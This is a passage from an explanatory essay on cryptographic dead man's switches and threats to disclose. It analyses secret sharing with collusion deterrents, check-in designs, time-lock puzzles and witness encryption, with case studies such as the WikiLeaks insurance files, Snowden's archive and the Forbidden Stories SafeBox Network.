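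Holders could also rebuild the secret without permission and sell it. In *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (2024), Dziembowski, Faust and Lizurej designed a cryptographic scheme in which illegal rebuilding leaves at least one colluder with proof that it happened. In *Breaking Omertà* (2025), Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues ask whether rewards would lead colluders to use such proofs against each other.

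In the simplest model, all the holders have to collude, and each gains *V* by doing so. Each holder pays a deposit slightly larger than *V* in advance. If exactly one colluder informs, everyone loses their deposit and the informer collects a reward larger than the deposit. If two or more inform, nobody gets a reward. When everyone else stays silent, each colluder does better by informing. But once somebody informs, the others lose more than they gained, so holders who foresee this won't collude.

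The colluders can respond with their own contract. Before colluding, each pays a second deposit into, for example, an automatic program on a blockchain that destroys all these deposits if anyone informs. Kelkar and colleagues call this smart collusion and show that it gets around earlier results in which rewards seemed to solve the problem. They prove that for any reward scheme, some retaliation contract of this kind can defeat it, even if the informers are anonymous and the scheme identifies every colluder. With *n* colluders, a retaliation deposit *n* − 1 times as large as the original deposit is always enough.

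They also prove that a good reward scheme can make retaliation very expensive. Suppose each holder deposits *V* plus an extra amount γ, and a lone informer collects everybody's deposits. The others have lost more than they gained, so they would have joined the colluders' contract only if it made the informer pay each of them more than γ. That requires each colluder to put up more than (*n* − 1) × γ. With 1,000 holders, an extra $1,000 from each is enough to withstand retaliation deposits of up to about $1 million each.

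A 3-of-9 scheme gains much less. When only some holders have to collude, the multiplier is the threshold minus one, here 2, so an extra $1,000 withstands only $2,000. Raising the threshold would increase the multiplier but make suppression easier. All nine holders also lose their deposits when someone informs, including the six who did not collude.

The positive results also require the designer to know *V*, or at least an upper limit on it. That is realistic for holders who jointly guard a cryptocurrency wallet, since they can't steal more than it contains. For damaging evidence, *V* is the size of the bribe, which the opponent chooses. Kelkar and colleagues suspect that good schemes may be impossible when *V* can change suddenly. They also assume that the holders care only about money, and they leave open the case in which the owner of a secret knows it too, as the employee knows her own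 evidence. Such an owner could pass the secret to one of the holders, who would accuse the others of colluding and split the reward with the owner.

Above all, rewards for informers deter only holders who rebuild the secret. If seven holders take the landlord's money and do nothing, there is no proof to submit. Making holders forfeit a deposit if they fail to produce a valid share on request might deter this, but then somebody has to decide whether a request is genuine.

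### Lost keys and forgotten laptops

Honest holders can also lose their part of a secret by mistake. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, by the security expert Schneier (2025), reports that the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to annul an election in November 2025. Three trustees each held part of the key to the votes, and decrypting the results required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee, Moti Yung, who is among the inventors of proactive secret sharing, lost his part. heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

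The new election requires keys from only two of the three trustees, instead of all three. If each trustee independently has a 5 percent chance of losing a key, this cuts the chance of failure from 14 percent to 0.7 percent. But it also allows two trustees to collude without the third.

Kacsmar and colleagues examine such failures by asking what an adversary could exploit at each step of a "ceremony", a term they borrow for a cryptographic method together with everything its users have to do and decide. They did not run an experiment with real users.

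In one example from Kacsmar and colleagues, a journalist, Alice, receives sensitive files and encrypts them on a laptop. She splits the key with her colleagues Bob and Carol so that any two of them can rebuild it, and puts the laptop in a bank's safety deposit box. Then Bob loses his share and Alice leaves the organisation. The colleagues can still open the files because Alice left on good terms and is willing to help. But the laptop holds the only copy of the encrypted files, so an opponent could suppress them by seizing it, without any of the shares and however many holders there were. Kacsmar and colleagues suggest giving every holder a copy of the encrypted files, which adds little expense and means that one surviving copy is enough.

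The dealer's computer is another weak point. If she fails to delete the original key from it, an opponent can take the key and ignore the holders. The same applies to the computer on which someone later rebuilds the key. Kacsmar and colleagues assume that the dealer is honest and that deletion works, and they do not consider hacked operating systems. Their findings are therefore optimistic for people whose opponent is very good at breaking into computers.

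Holders also have to know whom they are dealing with. If Alice had left after a quarrel, she could still have asked Carol for Carol's share, and nothing in Shamir's scheme would have stopped Carol from sending it. An opponent that can imitate Alice convincingly could do the same. Meeting in person makes impersonation harder, but an opponent that can close a border or detain a traveller could then keep the holders apart.

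The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American non-profit, developed Sunder, a desktop program meant to make secret sharing usable for journalists and activists. The idea grew out of conversations between Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency in 2013, and the developer Frederic Jacobs. In the foundation's main example, an activist gives several news organisations access to an encrypted drive and splits the passphrase among them. They agree to combine their shares only if she is arrested or killed. She could require, for instance, five of eight shares to recover the passphrase.

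Sunder never got beyond an early test version. The foundation warned that no outside expert had audited it and advised against using it when the stakes were high. Kacsmar and colleagues found that Sunder could detect false shares, because it signed each one. But it left users to encrypt and store large files themselves, and it had no way to shut out a holder who became untrustworthy.

In June 2019 the foundation announced that it had discontinued Sunder "upon evaluation", without giving further reasons, and archived the code. It recommended Mozilla SOPS and HashiCorp Vault instead. Engineers use these to manage passwords and keys for computer systems, so an activist who fears arrest would find them a poor substitute for Sunder.

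Sunder could enforce only the number of news organisations needed to open the drive. The condition about arrest or death was just an agreement between them. Any five that lost patience, or believed a false report of her arrest, could have opened the drive while she was still alive and free.

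## How does a dead man's switch release a secret?

The news organisations in the Sunder example had to judge whether someone had arrested or killed the activist. A dead man's switch replaces that judgement with a rule that releases the secret if the owner stops checking in. Hackaday (2026) compares the idea to Cold War systems designed to retaliate automatically after a nuclear strike, and says whistleblowers and journalists have occasionally used it so that nobody gains by abducting or killing them.

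Suppose the employee with the falsified safety test sets up a switch. It goes through a cycle:

1. **Check-in.** Every Monday she sends a message signed with a private key that only she has, and a timer starts again from zero.
2. **Missed check-in.** A Monday passes without a message, and the switch sends her a warning.
3. **Grace period.** She has another week to respond, in case she forgot or lost her phone.
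4. **Release.** If she stays silent, the switch publishes the file or tells the holders to combine their shares.

The easiest way to run the timer is on a rented server, but an opponent can seize the server. In *On the Heritage of Crypto Assets* (2022), Frédéric Prost describes a service called Sarcophagus that pays outsiders, known as archaeologists, to run the timer instead. The file sits in permanent public storage under two layers of encryption. The archaeologist can remove the outer layer, and the intended recipient can remove the inner one. The owner has to renew the outer layer by set dates, and if she misses one, the archaeologist removes that layer.

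Because silence sets off the release, an opponent can't stop it by jailing the employee or jamming her phone. That only starts the countdown.

### How long to wait

A dead man's switch can release the secret by mistake, because people miss check-ins for ordinary reasons. If the employee has a 1 percent chance of missing any given week's check-in, and a single miss triggers the release, the chance of a false release within a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or 41 percent. Requiring two misses in a row cuts this to about 0.5 percent, if the misses are independent, but it also gives the opponent another week to hunt for the holders.

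To see how these effects balance, suppose she has split the key to her files among nine holders, any three of whom can rebuild it. The opponent detains her just after a check-in and must disable seven holders before the release to prevent it. Each week, a slow opponent has a 30 percent chance of finding and disabling each remaining holder, and a fast one has a 60 percent chance. Either opponent would lose 100 if the files were disclosed. The bargain lasts a year, and every other part of the scheme works.

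| Misses before release | False release within a year | Slow opponent suppresses | Slow opponent concedes up to | Fast opponent suppresses | Fast opponent concedes up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.4% | 59 | 23% | 36 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 10% | 89 | 84% | 16 |
| 3 | 0.005% | 35% | 65 | 98% | 2 |

She should wait for two misses against the slow opponent. Against the fast one, a switch that releases after one miss gives her more leverage, even though it has a 41 percent chance of going off by mistake.

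Daily check-ins, with a release after three misses in a row, give the opponent three days instead of two or three weeks. If each check-in had an independent 1 percent chance of being missed, this rule would cause a false release in only about 0.04 percent of years. But misses on neighbouring days are rarely independent. Someone with a high fever on Monday probably still has it on Tuesday. If she has a 2 percent chance each year of an accident that leaves her unconscious for a month, *f* is at least 2 percent under any of these rules.

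Prost's *Inheritance and Blockchain* (2022) gives a coma as an example of this problem, and criticizes dead man's switches for demanding constant vigilance. It also points out that somebody may block the owner's check-ins on purpose. For example, the firm's opponent in a lawsuit might want the safety test published whether or not the firm keeps its bargain with the employee, and could jam her messages or even have her kidnapped. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for passing on AI agents when their owners die, describes the extreme case, in which a contract that automatically transfers something valuable when a particular person dies also works as a bounty on that person.

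### Blocked, forged and forced

An opponent that can't stop the switch from triggering can still block the release. It can raid the server, take down the website where the file should appear, or filter the emails. Spreading the release across many holders in several countries helps, as long as they don't all depend on one website or one program to learn that the switch's owner has gone silent.

An opponent can attract less attention by forging the check-ins. If it breaks into the employee's phone and copies her private key, it can detain her and keep sending a valid message every Monday, so nobody else sees anything wrong. She could require signatures from two devices kept in different places, but then a problem with either one would cause a missed check-in. If each device independently has a 1 percent chance of failing at each weekly check-in, requiring both raises the chance of at least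 one miss in a year from 41 to 65 percent.

Designs for inheritance tend to make forging a sign of life more rewarding, because they are built mainly to avoid taking property from someone who is still alive. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), another speculative design for AI agents that outlive their owners, lets any authenticated sign of life override all evidence of death. That rule is sensible for a will, but in a disclosure threat it would let an opponent with a stolen key stop the release indefinitely.

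If the opponent captures the owner, it may not need to steal the key. It can force her to check in, or offer to free her if she does, much as the landlord could pay the tenant to keep logging in. The grace period makes this worse because her captor can force her to cancel a real release the same way she would cancel a mistaken one.

A common defense against coercion is a duress code, a second password that seems to work normally but secretly starts the release. The captor can't tell which password it has been given until the files appear. But the captive has to be willing to use the code when publication may no longer help her and may bring revenge. A typing error could also release everything.

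She could instead check in by visiting a lawyer, who would ask to speak with her alone. This makes coercion harder, but an opponent watching her would learn where to find the lawyer. A video call would be more convenient, but a very capable opponent might be able to fake it.

### A switch with a security proof

Most of these schemes grew out of practical projects. In *Dead Man's Switch Cryptography*, Banerjee, Bozhko and colleagues (2026) set out to define exactly what a switch should achieve and to prove that a protocol achieves it. They say nobody had done this before.

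Their switch has two modes. After the owner's death, release mode gives the secret only to her nominees, while delete mode provably destroys it. Release mode comes closer to what the employee needs, but her nominees would still have to publish the files, so an opponent could threaten or bribe them. Delete mode would give the firm a reason to kill her, though it might suit someone whose files would endanger other people.

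The proof uses a framework called universal composability. Cryptographers first describe an ideal version of the task, in which an incorruptible party keeps the secret and follows fixed rules. They then show that an attacker can achieve no more against the real protocol than against the ideal version, even if many other protocols are running at the same time. Banerjee and colleagues prove this for both modes under the standard assumption that certain widely studied mathematical problems are hard to solve.

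A proof like this is only as useful as the rules in the ideal version. If the incorruptible party accepts any correctly signed message as a sign of life, it will also accept one from a thief or a coerced captive. The proof also can't show that the nominees will act or that anyone will believe them.

### Committees whose members speak once

In the protocol of Banerjee and colleagues, a changing committee holds the secret in shares and renews them, as in proactive secret sharing. The protocol extends a design from *Can a Public Blockchain Keep a Secret?* (Benhamouda, Gentry and colleagues, 2020), in which small committees guard a secret against an opponent that can break into any member it identifies. The design keeps members anonymous until they no longer hold any shares.

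A blockchain is a public record that many computers maintain together, and here it serves as a noticeboard. The committee hands over the secret as follows:

1. Every participant runs a private lottery on their own computer. The winners become nominators, and nobody else knows who they are until they post a message with proof that they won.
2. Each nominator picks a participant at random to be a future member, creates a one-time pair of keys, and encrypts the private key so that only that person can read it. The nominator posts the encrypted key beside its public partner. The encryption hides whom it is for.
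3. Each current member splits their share into pieces, one for each new public key, and encrypts them. The member then erases the share and the old keys, and only after that posts the pieces, with a proof that they are consistent.
4. The new members discover that they can open one of the posted keys. They collect the pieces meant for it and combine them into fresh shares of the same secret.

Each nominator and each member sends a single message. An opponent that sees a member's message learns who the member was, but by then the member no longer has the share.

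The opponent gets two chances to fill seats on the committee. If it controls 20 percent of the participants, it also controls about 20 percent of the nominators, who will all nominate its allies. The honest nominators choose at random, so a fifth of their picks also go to the opponent, which adds 16 percent of the seats for a total of 36 percent. With 30 percent of the participants, it would get 51 percent of the seats and could read the secret. Benhamouda and colleagues therefore require that the opponent control less than about 29 percent of the participants.

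Committees must also be large, or an unlucky draw could give the opponent a majority. Benhamouda and colleagues calculate an expected size of 889 members if the opponent controls 5 percent of participants, 7,759 at 20 percent and 38,557 at 25 percent. Since each member prepares a piece for each successor, even the smallest of these committees would post about 790,000 encrypted pieces at every handover.

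Later designs do better. *Nested YOSO MPC* (Abraham, Chouatt and colleagues, 2025), whose framework Banerjee and colleagues use, divides each committee into subcommittees and works if slightly more than half of all participants are honest. (YOSO stands for "you only speak once".) *Towards Practical Committee Sizes in YOSO MPC* (Kędzior, Mielniczuk and Venturi, 2026) needs only about 100 members because it fines those who fail to do their job. A rich opponent can outbid these fines, just as it can outbid the holders' deposits.

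### Would the members stay hidden?

In *Constant-Round YOSO MPC Without Setup*, Kolby, Ravi and Yakoubov explain that the speak-once rule is meant for an opponent that watches the network and attacks whoever looks important. In principle, the rule works even if the opponent sees all the traffic, because until a member posts, they only read the same public record as everybody else. Benhamouda and colleagues assume the opponent can see who posts each message, and they avoid relying on channels that hide the sender, which they call "notoriously hard" to build.

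That keeps members from being identified by their traffic, but it doesn't protect their computers. An opponent already inside a member's machine can see it open the one-time key, and one inside a nominator's machine can see whom the nominator picked. Benhamouda and colleagues count such machines as corrupted, so the secret's safety depends on how many there are. Their 29 percent limit may be high enough against a criminal gang, but an AI system that found a flaw in software used by most participants could exceed it in a day.

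Knowing where the machines are would help the opponent. In *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators*, Heimbach, Vonlanthen and colleagues (2024) ran four computers on the network of Ethereum, a large blockchain, for three days. They located more than 15 percent of its validators, the participants who check and approve new entries. This method would give an opponent a list of machines to attack in advance, though it would not reveal who sits on a secret committee. An opponent with far more than four computers could presumably make a longer list.

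A wealthy opponent could also buy seats, since participants on many blockchains have influence in proportion to the coins they own. An opponent that only wants to suppress the secret doesn't have to identify anybody. Benhamouda and colleagues assume that every posted message reaches everyone within a known time. If an opponent could shut down most of the network during a handover, the members would erase their shares and the new shares would never arrive.

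The employee herself gets no protection from the speak-once rule, because she has to check in again and again.

### Releasing a secret on a fixed date

Some schemes drop the check-in and release the secret at a set time. A set release time alone gives the employee no leverage. If the file comes out in June whatever the firm does, then *r* and *f* are equal, and the most the firm will concede, (*r* − *f*) × *L*, is zero.

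She can turn a fixed release date into a switch if she can postpone it. Each month she could give her holders a new version of the file, locked until the end of the following month, and ask them to delete the old one. The holders couldn't open a locked version early, even if they all conspired. But a holder who secretly kept an old version could open it on its original date. The schemes for locking the file differ mainly in whom she has to trust.

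In *ETHTID*, Stengele, Raiber and colleagues use a council whose members register with a program on Ethereum and usually pay a deposit. The members jointly create a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but the private key exists only in shares until the agreed time, when the members submit their shares and collect a reward. The program keeps the schedule and penalizes members who send false shares. The scheme can handle a council of more than 200 members.

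If 101 of 200 members can rebuild the key, then 99 can fail, take bribes or give in to threats without stopping the release. But any 101 can also rebuild it early, and Stengele and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prevent members from communicating in private. They designed the scheme for uses such as sealed-bid auctions. Its public register would give the firm a list of accounts to investigate. They also mention an earlier project, Kill Cord, whose owner could delay the release by checking in. She created the whole key herself, so an opponent could steal it from her computer.

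### Time-lock puzzles

A time-lock puzzle needs no council because it hides the secret behind a long calculation that can't be split among many computers to finish sooner. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, illustrates this by asking whether two women can have a baby in four and a half months.

The puzzle's creator multiplies two large primes to get a number *n*. The solver starts with 2 and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n* each time. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so adding a second computer doesn't speed up the work. The creator can take a shortcut to the result because they know the primes.

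Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so that *n* is 77, and *t* is 10. The solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The creator wants 2 raised to the power of 1,024 (2¹⁰). Because she knows the primes, she can replace 1,024 by its remainder after dividing by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16, which she uses to disguise the secret. In this tiny example the solver would soon notice that the results repeat, but with a large enough *n* the repetition would take longer to appear than anyone could wait.

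In April 1999, Rivest published a puzzle that takes about 80 trillion squarings to solve. He meant it to last 35 years, but Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved it 15 years early, in April 2019. According to Rivest, the computation took Fabrot three years and three months. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* describes his processor as an ordinary consumer one. A separate team solved the puzzle in May 2019 after two months of computing, using a new squaring method on a programmable chip.

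Rivest told MIT that nobody had found a way around the 80 trillion squarings, but that each had become much faster than he predicted. An opponent with one much faster chip would therefore have a great advantage over Fabrot, but a data centre with a million ordinary chips would not. The second team was about twenty times as fast as Fabrot. If the employee chose a puzzle that would take her friends a year on a home computer, an opponent with the same advantage would read her file in about 18 days and have more than eleven months to prepare before her friends could open it.

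An opponent that could design better chips than anyone else might have a much larger advantage, and one that could find the primes could use the creator's shortcut. Rivest issued a replacement puzzle in 2019 that should take at least 15 years to solve, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*. The estimate for the previous puzzle was off by 15 years, so it would be rash to rely heavily on a predicted date.

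Time-lock puzzles are nevertheless very hard to suppress, because once thousands of people have copies, the opponent has nobody in particular to bribe or arrest. For the same reason, the employee can't postpone the secret's release once she has published the puzzle.

### Timed release by a group of servers

A group of servers can give everyone the key at the same moment, which removes the advantage of faster chips. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) uses an existing network, the League of Entropy, whose servers jointly sign a new round number every few seconds to produce public random numbers. With the right kind of encryption, the signature on a round number also works as the key to any message locked until that round. The employee works out which round falls on the last day of June and encrypts her file to it.

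The servers don't need any record of her file, so the firm can't learn about it from them. Their operators are also hard to pressure as a group. The League of Entropy lists 18 member organisations, including the internet company Cloudflare, the University of Chile and the Ethereum Foundation. Stopping the network to block her file would disrupt everyone else who uses it.

An opponent that secretly took over enough servers could do more harm than one that stopped them, because it could sign future round numbers in advance and read every file locked with the network's key without anyone noticing. The members run shared software, so a single flaw could expose many of them. McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, reports that a flaw with a potentially very high impact was in that software from June 2024 until a member noticed it in February 2025. The developers released a fix the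 next day. They are confident that nobody had exploited the flaw on any major network, because an attack would have been obvious at once. An opponent that is much better at finding flaws might have found this one in less than eight months, and might find another that it can exploit without being noticed.

### Locking a secret to a condition

Witness encryption would in theory remove the need for servers, councils and holders. The owner encrypts a file to a mathematical statement, and anyone with a proof of the statement can use it to decrypt the file. The employee might choose the statement "this blockchain contains no check-in signed with my key for 30 days". Nobody would hold a decryption key that an opponent could steal. The opponent might still try to forge a version of the blockchain without her check-ins, so she would have to trust the blockchain's validators.

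The general form isn't practical yet. Benhamouda and colleagues call it a "cryptographic sledgehammer" and avoid it. Garg, Hajiabadi and colleagues (2025) describe it as highly inefficient, although versions for particular kinds of statement can be fast. In *Implementable Witness Encryption from Arithmetic Affine Determinant Programs*, Soukhanov, Rebenko and colleagues (2026) proposed a general scheme that they think people could run. A few months later, *Breaking ADP-Based Witness Encryption* (El Gebali, Rebenko and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group, demonstrated working attacks on other schemes from the same mathematical family. The employee would be taking a serious risk by publishing an encrypted file, because an opponent could save it and wait for an attack like that.

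### Proving a death

All the switches described so far react to silence, which is only weak evidence that something has happened to the owner. An official record of her death would be a more direct trigger. Prost's *On the Heritage of Crypto Assets* describes a French start-up, Ternoa, that planned to use government death registers as a trigger. The paper objects that hacking a register or bribing a clerk is easier than breaking a well-distributed system. If the opponent is the state that keeps the register, it doesn't need to hack or bribe anyone. A death register also wouldn't trigger the switch if the owner were imprisoned but alive.

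*Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets* (Prost, 2026) describes a switch meant to work without officials. Witnesses who believe that the owner has died each put money into a public account. Once the total passes a threshold, a waiting period begins. If the owner is alive, she can stop the process by signing a message. She then keeps the witnesses' money, which makes a false report expensive. If she stays silent, a group of registrars rebuilds a secret from its shares.

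Opening the will also requires someone to take a measurement from a physical object, such as a glass disc with a microscopic random surface. The manufacturer presses three to five copies from a master and destroys the master, and custodians keep the copies. Nobody stores the measurements digitally. If no custodian confirms the death, the process ends and the witnesses get their money back, minus a fee. An owner in hospital is therefore safe from a rich witness who wants to declare her dead, and she no longer has to watch constantly for false reports.

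Prost acknowledges that nobody has built the disc and that the security arguments are informal. The procedure adds a physical check to a bet but doesn't prove a death. A thief who steals the key for proving life can halt the process after the owner dies and collect the witnesses' money. No design can prevent an owner from giving that key away, because any secret that proves life can be passed to someone else.

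The scheme would also work badly for the employee. Prost calls for a waiting period of weeks, because the longer the period, the more an heir would have to pay to bribe blockchain validators to ignore the owner's signature. The employee's opponent would spend those weeks looking for the custodians. There are at most five copies of the disc, including her own, and if nobody produces one in time, her evidence stays locked.

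## Have threats to disclose protected anyone?

Few cryptographic designs for a dead man's switch have faced a determined opponent. Some simpler arrangements have, and in most known cases the opponent was a government.

### The WikiLeaks insurance files

In July 2010, days after releasing tens of thousands of American military reports from Afghanistan, the publisher WikiLeaks posted a 1.4-gigabyte encrypted file labelled "insurance". Anyone could download it, but the cryptographer Paul Kocher told the Taipei Times (2010) that its contents would stay unknown unless somebody revealed the key.

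WikiLeaks refused to discuss its encrypted "insurance" file, so nobody outside knew what would trigger its release. The Register's *Wikileaks publishes encrypted 'insurance' file* (2010) reported that outsiders speculated WikiLeaks would publish the passphrase if the United States moved against WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange. WikiLeaks posted another insurance file, of 88 gigabytes, in June 2016.

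British police arrested Assange in December 2010 and again in April 2019, after nearly seven years in Ecuador's London embassy. He then spent 62 months in custody fighting extradition to the United States. The day after the second arrest, The Week's *After Julian Assange’s arrest, fate of 88GB ‘insurance’ files uncertain* (2019) described the fate of the 2016 file as uncertain. There is no public report of anyone releasing a key since.

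WikiLeaks's encrypted files did not prevent Julian Assange's arrest. They may have been a bluff, or the key may have been meant for release only if he died. The people with the key may have decided that publishing would hurt him in court, or WikiLeaks may already have published the contents in the ordinary way. The American government also had no particular act to avoid, because the threat had no stated trigger.

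Assange seems to have made a more specific threat to his hosts. Ecuador's foreign minister said he had threatened the ambassador with a panic button that would bring "devastating consequences", and the Washington Examiner's *Assange arrest designed to avoid him pressing ‘devastating’ embassy panic button* (2019) adds that Ecuador claimed to have recordings. Nobody has established what the button was or linked it to the insurance files. According to Business Insider, Ecuador warned the British, who carried out the arrest so that Assange could not return to his room after learning of it. Ecuador took the threat seriously enough to change how it expelled him, but not to let him stay. Unlike a dead man's switch, a button that its owner has to press fails if an opponent seizes the owner quickly enough.

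### The cables and the printed passphrase

WikiLeaks also had more than 250,000 American diplomatic cables, many of which named people who had spoken to US diplomats in confidence. This archive was not part of a threat. Newspapers were publishing the cables with names removed, and nobody intended to release the full set in 2011. It came out anyway, through a chain of events that Christian Grothoff, a network security expert, described at Assange's extradition hearing, as reported in Computer Weekly's *WikiLeaks published unredacted cables after password was disclosed in book*:

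1. In summer 2010, Assange put the encrypted archive on a website and gave the passphrase to David Leigh, a journalist at the Guardian. Assange had offered him half the cables, but Leigh insisted on all of them.
2. In December 2010, after an attack had made the WikiLeaks site hard to reach, supporters copied its contents across the internet. Some of the copies included the encrypted archive, most likely by accident.
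3. In February 2011, Leigh and a colleague published a book about WikiLeaks that printed the passphrase.
4. On 25 August 2011, the German weekly Der Freitag reported that the archive and its passphrase were both on the internet.
5. Within days, other people had decrypted the cables and posted them. WikiLeaks then published the whole archive itself.

Grothoff testified for the defence, and the prosecution called him biased because he had signed a letter supporting Assange. The Guardian blamed Assange's carelessness and pointed out that one of his supporters had posted a large file of WikiLeaks data without consulting him on the day of Assange's 2010 arrest. NPR (2011) confirmed that the passphrase worked by downloading the file and opening it. Schneier (2011), in *Unredacted U.S. Diplomatic WikiLeaks Cables Published*, criticised WikiLeaks for possibly using the same key for this archive and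 the insurance file, but WikiLeaks said the keys were different.

This was a false release, because no attack had triggered it. The encryption was not broken, and Grothoff said nobody could have guessed the passphrase in a reasonable time. But WikiLeaks could not change the passphrase on copies that other people already had.

The release also hurt people who had no part in any bargain. Stöcker (2011) wrote in *Leak at WikiLeaks* that informants named in the cables had to fear for their lives. The Committee to Protect Journalists said an Ethiopian journalist fled his country after the cables named him, though WikiLeaks accused the committee of distorting the incident.

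### The unpublished CIA files

In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing CIA hacking tools under the name Vault 7 and claimed to have released only a fraction of what it had. This led to the best-documented case of an agency facing a threat to disclose. *Kidnapping, assassination and a London shoot-out* (Dorfman, Naylor and Isikoff, 2021) draws on interviews with more than 30 former American officials. According to US officials, Assange's colleagues held unpublished files that the CIA considered even more damaging, with instructions to publish them if one of the group were killed.

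Senior officials discussed kidnapping Assange anyway. CIA executives also asked for rough plans to kill him and other WikiLeaks members in Europe who had access to the files, so holding a copy may have put people in danger. According to CJR (2021), there is no sign anyone formally approved these plans, and it is unclear how serious the talk of killing was. Donald Trump, the president at the time, denied ever considering it.

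The restraints that Dorfman and colleagues describe had little to do with the unpublished files. White House lawyers thought kidnapping Assange would be illegal, the British refused to allow it on their territory, and some officials feared it would ruin a prosecution. The Justice Department secretly charged him in December 2017. The reported condition for releasing the files was a killing, so the government could arrest and prosecute him without triggering their release.

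The files were harder to reach. The CIA believed that only a handful of people had access to them and kept them on encrypted drives that they carried or locked in safes. By mid-2017 American spies knew where many WikiLeaks associates were travelling and whom they were talking to. Officials considered a cyberattack to erase any unpublished files they found online, but never found any. When asked whether the CIA had broken into homes to steal or wipe drives, a former official would say only that "some actions were taken". The public doesn't know whether every copy survived.

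Assange had tried to bargain before the tools came out. In January 2017 his lawyer Adam Waldman approached the Justice Department, and by March they were discussing limited immunity and safe passage out of the embassy so that Assange could talk to American officials. In return, according to The Hill's *Coming up Tuesday’s ‘Rising’*, Assange would have discussed protecting some sensitive information in future releases, among other things. No deal followed. emptywheel's *The Trump John Solomon Attempts to Blame Others for the Vault 7* (2019) stresses that Assange offered to black out details but never committed to withholding the release. The government would have gotten only part of what it wanted. In 2010, the State Department had refused to negotiate over the cables at all.

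The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024), which freed Assange, required him to do everything in his power to return or destroy unpublished information held by him or WikiLeaks. If that meant instructing WikiLeaks editors, the government settled for a sworn statement that he had done so. According to emptywheel's *The Damaging Precedent of the Julian Assange Espionage Guilty Plea*, the clause covers only material from Chelsea Manning, the army analyst who leaked the cables. Borchers, in *Zahlen, bitte! 2,325,961 Cablegate files from Wikileaks*, asks whether anyone can remove such files from the internet. There is little reason to credit the files with Assange's release, because he had already served more than five years and the government got a guilty plea.

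### Snowden's copies

Snowden gave journalists a large archive of National Security Agency documents in 2013 and reportedly passed encrypted copies to several other people. Techdirt's *Snowden's 'Dead Man's Switch' May Just Make Him A Bigger Target* (2013) reports that the unreleased documents were said to contain a blueprint of the agency's surveillance system. The holders would get the key if something happened to Snowden. Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists, said the purpose was to ensure nobody had an incentive to kill Snowden, and described the trigger as more nuanced than his death alone.

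The United States charged Snowden and sought his return, but Russia gave him asylum. There is no public evidence that American officials tried to kill him. But he was living in a rival nuclear power, and killing a famous whistleblower would have caused an uproar even without a dead man's switch. Journalists were already publishing from the archive, so the threat applied only to material they would otherwise have withheld.

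In *Snowden's Dead Man's Switch*, Schneier (2013) objected that he would worry more about being killed to get the documents released than about being killed to keep them secret. A switch that releases documents when its owner dies could give anyone who wants them published a reason to kill the owner.

Readers of Schneier's post replied that the United States would then have to protect Snowden from everyone else. The earlier threat worth 54, with *L* at 100, *r* at 0.59 and *f* at 0.05, shows how far this answers the objection. Adding a 20 percent chance that a third party kills the owner, which would trigger the release as reliably as an attack by the opponent, raises *f* to about 0.16 and cuts the concession from 54 to 43. The opponent would therefore pay up to 11 for guards who removed the danger entirely.

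However, a government that wants to keep someone alive may do so by imprisoning him. One reader observed that the switch made it more urgent for the United States to capture Snowden before anyone else killed him. Others doubted that a third party would kill him, since a foreign intelligence service would rather have the files to itself than see them published.

### The Guardian's hard drives

The Guardian held some of Snowden's files in London, and other copies were in New York and Brazil. The paper made no conditional threat, because it intended to keep reporting whatever the British government did. Officials threatened legal action unless the paper surrendered or destroyed its copy. On 20 July 2013, Guardian staff used drills and angle grinders to destroy the computers in the basement while two technicians from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, watched.

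Alan Rusbridger, the Guardian's editor at the time, had already told officials about the copies abroad, and the paper continued the work from its American office. The copies protected the information almost perfectly but did not stop the government from acting against the paper. Officials had also argued that foreign spies might steal the files from the Guardian's offices, and destroying one copy reduces the chance of theft even if others survive. An opponent worried about who else might read a secret may attack its holder even with no hope of suppressing the secret.

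### Finishing a colleague's work

Forbidden Stories, a non-profit founded by the French journalist Laurent Richard in 2017, continues the investigations of journalists who have been killed, jailed or threatened. Through its SafeBox Network, reporters in danger can store their unfinished work with colleagues abroad, who will complete and publish it if the reporters can't.

Rafael Moreno, a Colombian journalist who investigated corruption, contacted Forbidden Stories about sharing his material shortly before a gunman killed him in October 2022. An international team published the results of his investigations the following April. After a car bomb killed the Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia in 2017, 45 journalists from 18 news organisations continued her work through Forbidden Stories, although she had not stored it with the network beforehand.

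Moreno was killed, but his work survived. His death isn't a fair test of deterrence, because there is no evidence that his killers knew he had been in touch with anyone abroad.

SafeBox also differs from the tenant's threat because the reporter doesn't offer to stay silent. Suppose a corrupt mayor expects to lose 20 if a local reporter publishes her story and 100 if newspapers around the world do. If he leaves her alone, he loses 20. If he kills her, and the chance that her colleagues finish the story is 0.59, he expects to lose 59. Even ignoring the risk of prison, he is better off leaving her alone as long as he believes that chance is above 0.2. The protection comes from the wider coverage that would follow an attack, so it works only if the mayor knows about the network and thinks foreign coverage would hurt him.

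Forbidden Stories says it wants to show that killing a journalist won't kill the story. There doesn't seem to be any independent evidence that would-be killers have changed their plans because of its work.

### Why deterrence is hard to observe

When a threat to disclose works, no attack follows, but usually none would have followed without the threat either. Suppose the United States would have attacked Snowden with a probability of 10 percent if his switch had no effect on its decision and 2 percent if the switch deterred it. Someone who initially thought both equally likely should, after seeing no attack, raise the chance that the switch deterred it from 50 to only 52 percent. An attack would have lowered that chance to 17 percent. The survival of a few well-known leakers is therefore very weak evidence that such threats protect people.

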